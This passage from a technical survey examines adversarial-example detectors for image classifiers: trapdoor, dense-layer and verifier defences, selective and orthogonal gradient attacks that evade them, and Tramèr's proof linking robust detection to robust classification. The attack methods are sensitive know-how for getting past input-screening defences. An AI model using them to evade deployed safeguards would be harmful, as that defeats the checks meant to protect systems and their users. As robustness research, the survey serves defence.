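| USAD | 100% → 82% | 100% → 100% |

The objective has no term for the other layers, but this is harmless in itself because USAD uses only the last hidden layer. The short search is a greater concern. Zhou and colleagues cite Kaya and colleagues' attack as an inspiration, but they report using five steps for all their iterative attacks, compared with Kaya and colleagues' 200. The published objective also has no weight to balance its two parts. It adds up $N$ classification losses and subtracts one statistic, and variance discrepancy can never exceed 1. Even so, the attack reduced the detection rate of variance discrepancy on sets of ten from 100% to 19%, so a longer and better balanced search could plausibly weaken the combined detector more than the published attack did.

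The adaptive attack also compared the adversarial examples with their own originals, and did not choose guide images to match the new classes. An untargeted attack may push many images into the same few classes, which changes the mix of features even if each image looks typical of its new class. A stronger test would use guide sets with matching classes, try several weights on the detector's statistic, and run for hundreds of steps. It would also have to include noisy copies of each image in the search, because the covariance measure depends on how features change when noise is added.

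## Attacks that keep the classifier and detector objectives apart

The adaptive attack on USAD had no weight to balance its two objectives. The usual remedy is to add one, but a weighted sum can fail even when the attacker tunes it carefully. Bryniarski and colleagues argue that such failures have made weak detectors look strong, and they propose two attacks that keep the objectives apart.

### How a weighted sum misleads the search

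Lowering either the classifier loss $L$ or the detector score $D$ reduces the weighted sum $L + \lambda D$, even if the image already reaches the target class or the detector already accepts it, respectively. In an invented example, the image reaches the target class when $L$ is below 0.7, and the detector accepts it when $D$ is below 0.

| Image | $L$ | $D$ | Sum, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Sum, $\lambda = 0.4$ | Sum, $\lambda = 1$ |
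|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | −3 | 1.40 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 2.01 |

Only A is a successful attack. B evades the detector by a wide margin but never reaches the target class, and C is well inside the target class but the detector rejects it. The search selects C with a weight of 0.2 and B with a weight of 1, because A has the lowest sum only for weights between about 0.28 and 0.48. Bryniarski and colleagues call this failure perturbation waste, because the attack keeps using its perturbation budget on a condition that already holds while the other one still fails.

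The weight also has to work at every stage of the search. A value that works near the end may be wrong at the start, and in the worst case no single value works throughout, as with Carlini and Wagner's first loss for the dropout detector.

Even a well-chosen weight does not help much when the two gradients conflict. Suppose that the best step of length 1 for fooling the classifier is (1, 0), and the best step of length 1 for evading the detector is (−0.8, 0.6). Their sum is (0.2, 0.6), which moves the image only 0.2 in the classifier's direction, compared with 1 for the classifier step alone. Progress in the detector's direction also falls from 1 to 0.2, since $0.2 \times (-0.8) + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. If the two steps were exactly opposite, their sum would be zero and the search would stop, even if a successful image lay nearby.

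### Selective and orthogonal steps

Selective projected gradient descent follows only one gradient at a time. At each step it moves the image against

$$v = \begin{cases} \nabla L(x', t) & \text{if } C(x') \neq t, \\ \nabla D(x') & \text{if } C(x') = t, \end{cases}$$

and then clips it to the budget as usual. While the image is outside the target class, every step works on the class. Once it is inside, every step lowers the detector's score, and if one of them pushes the image back out, the next step returns to the class. The attack needs no weight, and it doesn't matter if one gradient is a thousand times larger than the other. It doesn't need the detector's threshold either, because it goes on lowering the score for as long as the class is right.

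Selective steps can still undo part of each other's progress. In the example, the classifier step (1, 0) sets the detector's objective back by 0.8, and the detector step (−0.8, 0.6) then sets the classifier's objective back by 0.8. The two steps add up to (0.2, 0.6), the same as the plain sum.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes from each step the part that would disturb the other objective:

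$$v = \begin{cases} \nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla D}{\|\nabla D\|^2}\,\nabla D & \text{if } C(x') \neq t, \\[2ex] \nabla D - \dfrac{\nabla D \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if } C(x') = t. \end{cases}$$

The detector step in the example becomes (−0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6). To first order, it makes 0.36 units of progress against the detector and leaves the classifier's loss unchanged. By the same calculation, the classifier step becomes (0.36, 0.48), which makes 0.36 units of progress against the classifier and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

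The two orthogonal steps add up to (0.36, 1.08), which is 1.8 times the plain sum. On a linear loss surface, an attacker who always took the steps in pairs would therefore gain only speed. The advantage comes from taking one kind of step without the other, which lets the attacker work on the unmet condition without giving up the one already met.

"To first order" means that the step must be small enough for curvature not to matter. Clipping can also spoil the orthogonality, as can the sign operation that attackers normally use with an $L_\infty$ budget. For example, taking signs turns (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1), which worsens the detector's objective by 0.2. Bryniarski and colleagues write their update with the gradient itself rather than its sign.

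The formula printed in the 2021 paper doesn't match the accompanying text, so anyone rebuilding the attack should check it. In the usual notation, the formula subtracts the part of the detector's gradient that lies along the classifier's gradient, but the text makes clear that the result should be orthogonal to the other gradient. In the example, the printed formula gives (1.8, 0), a longer classifier step that still disturbs the detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains a detector on adversarial examples, prints the projection the same way.

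### Trapdoors

Most feature-space detectors look for features that are unlike those of ordinary images. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, instead planted weaknesses in the classifier and looked for features that resembled them. They called these weaknesses trapdoors, or honeypots. To protect a class $t$, the defender does the following:

1. Blend a faint random pattern into some of the training images and label them as $t$. In the version that protects every class, each class has its own pattern of five 3 × 3 squares. The new pixel value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the pattern, so a pixel at 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 110.
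2. Train the classifier on the original and altered images.
3. Average the features of many images that contain the pattern, taken just before the softmax. This average is the signature $S_t$.
4. When the network classifies a new input as $t$, measure the cosine similarity between its features $\phi(x)$ and the signature, and reject the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold:

$$D(x) = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot S_t}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|S_t\|}.$$

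The pattern gives a gradient search an easy route to class $t$, and Shan and colleagues expected attacks to take it. They prove that an input whose features closely resemble the trapdoor's will very probably be classified as $t$, but acknowledge that this does not prove every attack will produce such an input. Other routes to the class may remain, and an attacker who knows the signature can look for them.

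Shan and colleagues ran six oblivious attacks on each of four datasets, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for those that use a fixed budget, and the detector caught at least 94% of the examples at a false positive rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10, protecting all classes lowered accuracy on clean images only from 87.3% to 86.9%. High-confidence examples, which had defeated local intrinsic dimensionality, were no harder to catch. The detection rate stayed between 97% and 100% for confidence parameters from 0 to 100, probably because optimizing for higher confidence moves an example further into the trapdoor.

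The evaluation also covered attackers who tried to remove the trapdoors. Even an attacker who had the original, trapdoor-free classifier could not make examples that transferred to the protected one more than 3% of the time. But these attackers searched on a different network, so the result gives little evidence about a direct search on the protected network with the signature in the objective.

### Carlini's break and the reply

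Shan and colleagues gave Nicholas Carlini early access to the code for their honeypot defence before it appeared at a conference in 2020. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) began with a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the cosine similarity, using a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. He tuned the weight by hand and found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked.

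Carlini's first attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain why his worked. He then switched to alternating steps and made the classifier steps orthogonal to the detector's gradient, which reduced the AUROC to 2% and left the detector unable to catch any adversarial inputs at a false positive rate of 10%.

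Keeping the signature secret did not help. The defence relies on ordinary attacks producing features similar to the signature, so an attacker can estimate the signature by averaging the features of a batch of ordinary adversarial examples.

Shan and colleagues accepted the result, writing in the final version of their paper that Carlini's two attacks, one with the signature and one without, "effectively break" the basic defence. They proposed comparing only a random 5% of the features and changing the selection frequently. On MNIST this reduced the success rate of the attack that used the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. Planting several trapdoors per class added little against that attack, but combined with random selection it brought the success rate of the attack without the signature below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary, and they cover only MNIST's handwritten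 digits.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the defence a year later, using the CIFAR-10 models that Shan's group had released. Their targeted attack succeeded every time with the detector's false positive rate set at 5%, even with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the original. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the examples evaded their detector. The attacked version left out a random sample of the features, but it used the same sample for the signature and the test. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the defender kept changing the sample, although an attacker could average over many samples, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout.

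Feature matching also works against trapdoor defences. In *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, He, Zhu and colleagues made adversarial examples whose features were indistinguishable from those of benign images in the target class. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) applies a related attack to a trapdoor defence for text classifiers.

### Dense-layer analysis

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, returned to the idea of a second network that reads hidden features. Their method, dense-layer analysis, combines the activations of all the fully connected ("dense") layers into one list and feeds it to an "alarm" network trained on clean and adversarial images.

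On MNIST the alarm network missed 1% of oblivious adversarial examples and rejected 2% of clean images, on average. On CIFAR-10 it missed 16% and rejected 22%. It did worst against Carlini and Wagner's attack, catching 72% of those examples on one CIFAR-10 network, with a false positive rate of 24%, and 78% on a residual network, with a false positive rate of 37%. These results are weak, given that the attacker ignored the detector and the alarm network had trained on the same attack.

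Sperl and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, using the loss that Carlini and Wagner designed for a second-network detector. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST, with 62% more distortion than an attack on the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 84.1% of the time, but the mean $L_2$ distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06. They considered this 36-fold increase a significant gain in security.

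The settings suggest another explanation. On MNIST, the attack ran for up to 3,000 iterations in each of 20 rounds of binary search for the constant $c$, compared with 100 iterations in each of 5 rounds on CIFAR-10. A search that short could easily have produced much larger changes than necessary.

Bryniarski and colleagues' results support this. On models from Sperl's group, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.7), both of their attacks succeeded every time at a false positive rate of 5%. With a budget of 0.01 (an $L_2$ distance of at most 0.55), selective descent still succeeded 83% of the time. The lower false positive rate made the detector easier to evade than at 22%, but this cannot account for the whole difference, because selective descent succeeded 86.5% of the time with the larger budget even when the detector rejected half of all clean images.

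### Results on all four defences

Bryniarski and colleagues also attacked two detectors that do not score hidden features. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that applies a wavelet transform to the image. The steganalysis detector checks for disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from techniques for finding messages hidden in images. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%. The first three detectors protected CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the last protected an ImageNet classifier.

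| Defence | Original evaluation | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.031 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 100% |

The steganalysis result applies to a rebuilt detector. The original code was hard to use, so Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network and approximated the pixel statistics with a smooth function.

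Orthogonal steps helped most when the false positive rate was 50%, so that the attack had to push the score lower than that of a typical clean image. Against trapdoors with a budget of 0.01, orthogonal descent then succeeded 93% of the time and selective descent 50.5%. (The text of the paper gives more than 99.9% for this false positive rate, but its table gives 93% and, for the larger budget, 92%.)

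The gap between the first column of results and the others does not measure the benefit of separating the objectives, because the original evaluations differed in their attacks and settings. The figure for dense-layer analysis also leaves out Sperl and colleagues' own adaptive attack, which succeeded far more often with larger changes to the inputs. A fair comparison would run a well-tuned weighted sum of the objectives on the same models and for the same number of steps as the attacks that separate them. In Carlini's test of trapdoors, which comes closest to this, the weighted sum had already made the detector useless.

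### When orthogonal steps do not help

The projection did the clearest harm against Dense-layer analysis with the smaller budget, where it cut the success rate from 83% to 37.4%, possibly because it discards most of a step when the gradients are nearly opposite. If the cosine between the two desired directions is −0.99, an orthogonal step makes only 2% of the progress that a full step would. If they are exactly opposite, the orthogonal step has zero length, while a selective step still moves the image.

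The projection can also remove useful movement when the gradients point in similar directions. If the detector's direction were (0.8, 0.6) instead of (−0.8, 0.6), following it would help with both objectives, but the projection would still reduce it to (0, 0.6). An attacker can avoid this by projecting only when the directions conflict.

Carlini regards alternating steps as equivalent with or without the projection if the attacker can run enough of them, so the projection matters mainly for short searches. In some attacks, the classifier and detector objectives don't conflict. High-confidence examples defeated local intrinsic dimensionality without a detector term, and logit matching defeated the noise test with a single objective.

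If the detector's gradient is misleading, no way of combining it with the classifier's gradient can make up for that. This happens, for example, when the set of nearest neighbours changes from step to step. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with a similar obstacle. The detector computes two scores. One measures how badly small networks reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer, and the other measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed. The detector then replaces each score with its rank among the scores of ordinary images, maps the ranks to a normal distribution and adds the squares of the resulting values.

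A rank changes only when the raw score passes another image's score, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and projecting it still gives zero. If an input scores above every ordinary image, as an adversarial one may, its rank stays the same even under much larger changes to the score. An attacker can avoid this problem by using the raw scores, but must not push them too low, because the squares also penalise unusually low scores.

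Yun and colleagues ran orthogonal descent first and then a weighted-sum attack with repaired gradients. When the detector was not paired with an adversarially trained classifier, the second attack left it with a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a false positive rate of 5%. Because the weighted-sum attack did such serious damage, a test that used only orthogonal descent would have been incomplete.

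Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) use the honeypot idea in reverse to check whether an attack is strong enough. They alter the classifier so that an adversarial example that the detector accepts is certain to exist within the budget, then run the attack. If the attack finds nothing, its failure against the real defence is no evidence of robustness. Because an attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector, they repeat it with the detector's decision reversed, so that the attack has to find an input the detector would normally reject. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences, some with detectors and some without, failed the check.

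## Whether any detector can withstand an attacker who knows it

When an attack on a detector fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is weak, and researchers have mainly found out which by trying better attacks. Tramèr devised a check that needs no attack. He proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can use it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. A claim of robust detection therefore implies a claim of robust classification, and researchers have a much better idea of how robust classifiers can be.

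### From detector to classifier

Let $f$ be a classifier with a detector. As before, it is robust on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and accepts no input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ under a wrong label. The new classifier handles an input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return its label.
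3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose $f$ is robust on $x$, and an attacker submits an input $\hat{x}$ no further than $\epsilon/2$ from $x$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects it, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts $x$. The search may return a different input $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

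$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

Since $f$ accepts $x'$, and $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, $f$ labels $x'$ as $y$ too. The new classifier is therefore right on every image on which $f$ is robust. On clean images it is at least as accurate as $f$, because it copies every label that $f$ returns.

For example, an image might have a single pixel of brightness 100, and the detector $f$ might be robust to changes of up to 8 levels. If an attacker moves the pixel to 104 and $f$ rejects it, the search covers 100 to 108. These values are all within 8 of the original, so any that $f$ accepts has the right label. If the attacker could move the pixel to 105, the search would cover 101 to 109. It would miss the original and might return a wrong label at 109, which is outside the range where $f$ is robust.

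Tramèr points out that the same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

### From classifier to detector

The converse construction turns a classifier $g$ that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the detector searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If $g$ labels any of them differently from $\hat{x}$, the detector rejects $\hat{x}$. Otherwise it accepts $\hat{x}$ with the label from $g$.

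Suppose $g$ is robust on $x$, so it returns the correct label $y$ everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. The detector therefore accepts $x$ with the label $y$. If it also accepts some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, then $g$ gives a single label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so that label must be $y$.

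Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary distance measure. The second theorem needs a midpoint, which exists for the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms but not for every measure. The first needs only the triangle inequality, but this still excludes adversarial patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by its number of adjacent pixels, which does not satisfy the inequality.

The second construction lowers accuracy on clean images. The detector rejects any clean image within $\epsilon/2$ of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the robust accuracy of $g$, the share of images that $g$ still labels correctly under attack. If $g$ has a robust accuracy of 79%, the detector accepts and correctly labels 79% of clean images. Its false positive rate would be far above the usual 5%.

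### What the search costs

Neither construction is practical. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine brightness levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to search. A defender could try gradient descent on the detector's score instead, but the proof requires a search that always finds an accepted input if one exists. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector for a task on which no fast classifier is robust.

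Some theoretical results suggest that such tasks could exist. Two groups have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem does not extend these results to detectors, because a robust detector would yield only a slow robust classifier, which the results do not rule out.

Tramèr nevertheless thinks a slow robust classifier would be about as surprising as a fast one, mainly because the construction needs no extra training data, and data seems to be what robust classifiers lack. Schmidt and colleagues proved for one synthetic task that robustness requires more data however much computation is available. They also found that adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images used for training, so the errors arise on new images. The new classifier also uses its unlimited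 computation only when it classifies an input, while the underlying detector was trained with an ordinary amount. This is an argument about plausibility, and it would no longer be persuasive if someone found a way to use extra computation at test time to gain robustness.

Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, do carry over to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues described tasks on which any classifier that is accurate on clean data must have a certain error rate under attack at distance $\epsilon$. A detector that did better at $2\epsilon$ would yield a classifier that beat this limit at $\epsilon$, so no such detector exists. (The paper gives the distance for detectors as $\epsilon/2$, but the theorem supports only $2\epsilon$.)

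### Checking a claimed detection rate

To use the theorem as a check, Tramèr converts a detector's error rates into a robust accuracy. The defended classifier can fail on an image in three ways: it mislabels the clean image, it rejects the clean image, or it accepts an adversarial version with a wrong label. Adding up the three rates gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{classifier error} - \text{false positive rate} - \text{missed attacks}.$$

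The sum may count the same image more than once, so the true figure can only be higher.

Suppose a paper reports that a CIFAR-10 detector catches 97% of attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, at a false positive rate of 5%, and that the classifier's error on clean images is 5%. The robust accuracy is then at least 100 − 5 − 5 − 3 = 87%. By the theorem, a classifier without a detector could reach 87% at 4/255. The best result Tramèr knew of at that budget, from 2021 and without additional training data, was about 79%. Either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification that the paper didn't recognize, or the attack used to test it was too weak. The same reasoning applies to any detection rate above 89% if the two error rates stay the same. A check made today should use the current record, which would raise the 89% threshold if it is higher.

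The formula cannot use an AUROC, so Tramèr surveyed 14 published detectors whose papers gave enough information about their error rates. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows some of those discussed in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
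| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | $L_\infty$ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | $L_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | $L_\infty$ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

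Most of these figures come from oblivious attacks, but Tramèr reads them as estimates of the worst case. This reading is harsh on papers that claimed only to detect particular attacks, but anyone who wanted to deploy the detector would have to read the figures the same way.

Raghuram and colleagues ran adaptive attacks that allowed an $L_2$ change of 8.9 on MNIST. Tramèr notes that the average MNIST image is closer than that to some image of a different digit. As with the unlimited attack on local intrinsic dimensionality, an attacker could often succeed by substituting a clean image of another class. The reported detection rate of at least 95%, at a false positive rate of up to 20%, is therefore better evidence that the attack's search was weak than that the detector is strong.

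A detector can pass the check and still not be robust. The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, but logit matching later reduced its detection rate to zero.

### Detection with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for certain images, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and detector, because it covers every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker finds it.

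Tramèr's second construction has a practical version that uses certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's answer is the same everywhere within a given distance of an input. For some classifiers, a defender can compute certificates quickly for many inputs. The defender can then replace the impossible search with this computation and reject every input for which it fails. It sometimes fails even though the answer is constant, so this detector rejects more clean images than an exact search would.

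Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a certified detector more directly. On CIFAR-10 it has a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr compared it with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, which reaches 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. Being able to reject inputs therefore gave similar accuracy at twice the perturbation budget, almost exactly as the theorems predict. This agreement was not inevitable, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification by letting a defender check every input in range one by one.

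So some detectors can withstand an attacker who knows them, but at the usual budget this has been proved for little more than a third of test images. A successful attack may or may not exist for the rest.

### Detectors trained on attacks against themselves

Adversarial training made classifiers more robust in practice, though without proofs, and a defender can train a detector the same way. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017 with changes of a single brightness level. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri developed the idea further in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (2019).

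They train one detector $h_k$ for each class $k$. When the classifier labels an input as a frog, the frog detector decides whether it is a real frog or an image from another class that someone has altered. Its training objective is

$$\min_{h_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\left[L(h_k(x),\, 1)\right],$$

where 1 stands for "genuine" and 0 for "altered". The inner maximum is an attack on the detector. At each step of training, projected gradient descent changes trucks, cats and other images until they look as much like frogs to the detector as the budget allows, and the detector learns to reject them. The training is asymmetrical because it leaves the real frogs unaltered. If an attacker alters a frog and the detector rejects it, no harm is done.

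A real attacker would also have to make the classifier output "frog". Yin and colleagues drop this condition, so they train each detector against a stronger attacker than necessary and don't use the classifier in training. They can even discard the classifier and label each input with the class whose detector gives the highest score. Detection and robust classification then become the same task, as one would expect from Tramèr's theorems.

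To test the whole system, they first used Carlini and Wagner's extra-class loss. The search got stuck, with the image crossing back and forth over the classifier's decision boundary while the detector kept rejecting it firmly. They then switched to a loss that targets the classifier until the label is wrong and then targets the detectors, essentially the selective descent that Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two years later. The detector part of this loss is flawed because it raises the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, but the system uses only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts. For example, the loss may raise the truck detector's score on an image that the classifier labels a frog, which doesn't help the image evade detection.

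Yin and colleagues report that their best models raised the mean $L_2$ change needed for an attack from 3.68 to 5.65 on MNIST and from 1.1 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The lower figures are Carlini and Wagner's earlier measurements for dropout. The paper describes the method as giving a performance guarantee, but the evidence is that stronger settings of the same attack did not do much better, which is useful but does not prove a guarantee.

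In Tramèr's survey, this defence has an implied robust accuracy of at least 90% on CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 1.7, while the best classifier reached 66% at half that budget. The 90% is also hard to reconcile with a mean distortion of 1.5. If 90% of images needed a change of more than 1.7, the mean would be above 1.53 even if the rest needed no change, so the two figures probably describe different models or thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence and twelve others in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks.

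### Three detectors from 2026

Designers continue to publish detectors that they have tested with their own adaptive attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the classifier's answers. In *GraphRectify*, they built a detector that uses features from four stages of a network and can be adapted to a new network. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* depends on a string of bits that the defender keeps secret. The table gives the results of the designers' own $L_\infty$ or feature-based attacks.

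| Detector | What the attacker does not know | Budget | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Nothing withheld | 8/255 | 5.1–5.6% | Accepts 51–58% of successful attacks |
| *GraphRectify* | Nothing withheld | 8/255 | Not given | AUROC of 87.7% |
| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | The secret bits | Not given with the result | Not given with the result | Detects 84–90% of attacks |

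Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. The classifier then stays fixed while the verifier trains on images altered to make the classifier choose a wrong class, make the verifier miss the true class, and make certain hidden features resemble those of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. At test time, the system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier chose.

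In three different searches within the $L_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, between 57.1% and 57.5% of successful attacks got past the verifier. This agreement makes it less likely that the searches got stuck. But each attack aimed at a wrong class fixed in advance, and an attacker who could choose the easiest of the nine wrong classes would do better.

This claim passes Tramèr's check. The classifier's error on CIFAR-10 is 7.0% and the false positive rate is 5.6%, so the robust accuracy is at least 100 − 7.0 − 5.6 − 57.2, or about 30%. If clean rejections and evasions are independent, it is about 38%. The adversarially trained classifier from Mądry's group had a robust accuracy of 47% at nearly the same perturbation budget, without the option to reject inputs. The two-network system's advantage is its accuracy on clean images, where the classifier gets 93% right, compared with 85.7% for the verifier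 alone.

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left the adaptive examples out of the verifier's training, it accepted 99.8% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, up from 53.8%. When they left out only the term for hidden features, it accepted 51.1%, down from 57.2%. That term, which makes the training examples resemble the target class in feature space, slightly weakened detection but improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

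They also attacked several simpler detectors, using each detector's own score. One used a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix, which accounts for each feature's variance but ignores correlations between features. On CIFAR-10 it accepted every successful attack. These attacks made small changes that had to cause a misclassification, so the result fills part of the gap in the evidence on Mahalanobis detectors, but the detector was a simplified version of the one Lee and colleagues designed.

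The verifier did much worse when the attacker had an $L_2$ budget of 3.0, accepting 95.6% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. This may be partly because the budget is larger, since a perturbation within 8/255 has an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.7 on these datasets. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the verifier accepted only 37.6%. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept these photographs at their original size of 27,648 values, an $L_2$ budget of 3.0 was comparatively small, since a perturbation within 8/255 can reach an $L_2$ distance of 5.2.

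### When more steps make the attack weaker

*GraphRectify* trained its detector only on ten-step attacks against the classifier, and used attacks aimed at both classifier and detector only in the final tests. The detector still had an average AUROC of 87.7% across three datasets, several pairs of networks and four kinds of attack. This result is unexpected, given that the later verifier became almost useless without adaptive training.

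The breakdown by attack suggests that the searches were at fault:

| Attack on classifier and detector | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1 | 83.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20 | 87.4% |
| Logit-margin loss | 40 | 88.5% |
| Adaptive step size | 100 | 91.2% |

The 100-step attack was the easiest to detect. An attacker with 100 steps could take one large step and stop, so a well-designed long attack should never be weaker than a short one. All four attacks added the classifier's loss and the detector's loss with equal weights, which can waste perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%, so their weakness lies in how they handled the detector.

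At a fixed threshold, the detector correctly labeled 70.8% of inputs as clean or adversarial. If half of all inputs were clean, its false positive and miss rates add up to 58.4%. The classifiers' average error on clean images was 15%, so Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 27%, which is too modest a claim to raise suspicion. The doubts about this detector come from the pattern of its results and the attack's fixed weights, which the formula cannot take into account.

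### Keeping part of the detector secret

Once the defender has chosen the detector's secret bits, the detector is a fixed function, and Tramèr's theorem applies to it as to any other. But the defender can admit that successful adversarial examples exist and claim only that nobody can find them without knowing the bits.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* uses the bits to round pixel values to prime numbers. The defender multiplies each value by $10^k$, drops the fractional part, and rounds to the next prime below or above, depending on the secret bit for that position. With $k = 2$, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector finds the input's neighbours among the rounded images and, separately, among the features of a network. It then compares the two neighbourhoods by their internal distances and their mix of labels, at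 a local and a global scale. A small trained classifier decides from six numbers. The designers expected an attack to move an image far in feature space but hardly at all among the rounded images.

The word "provable" refers to a lower bound on the mismatch between the two neighbourhoods of an adversarial image. In simplified notation it is

$$2\theta(1-\theta) \cdot \max(0,\ \Delta - 2s - D)^2.$$

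Here $\Delta$ is the gap in distance between the near and far neighbours of the clean image in feature space, $\theta$ is the share of far neighbours, $s$ is the most the attack can shift these distances (with an allowance for a changed label), and $D$ is the width of the neighbourhood among the rounded images. A larger perturbation weakens the guarantee and eventually removes it, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the bound grows with the square of the perturbation. If $\Delta - D$ is 5, for example, a shift of 1 gives a squared term of 9, a shift of 2 gives 1, and a shift of 3 gives 0. The bound grows only if one ignores the maximum in the formula and squares a negative number. The result is therefore not a certificate of the kind that Sheikholeslami and colleagues provide.

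That leaves the measured detection rates. In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew the classifier, the feature extractor and the rounding method, and averaged over random guesses of the bits. The attack maximised

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_b\left[C(x', x; b)\right],$$

where $C$ measures how far the features of $x'$ have moved from those of the original image $x$, both in the network and after rounding. The detector caught between 84% and 90% of the resulting images on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. Its precision and recall against ordinary projected gradient descent imply a false positive rate of about 3%, if that test had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

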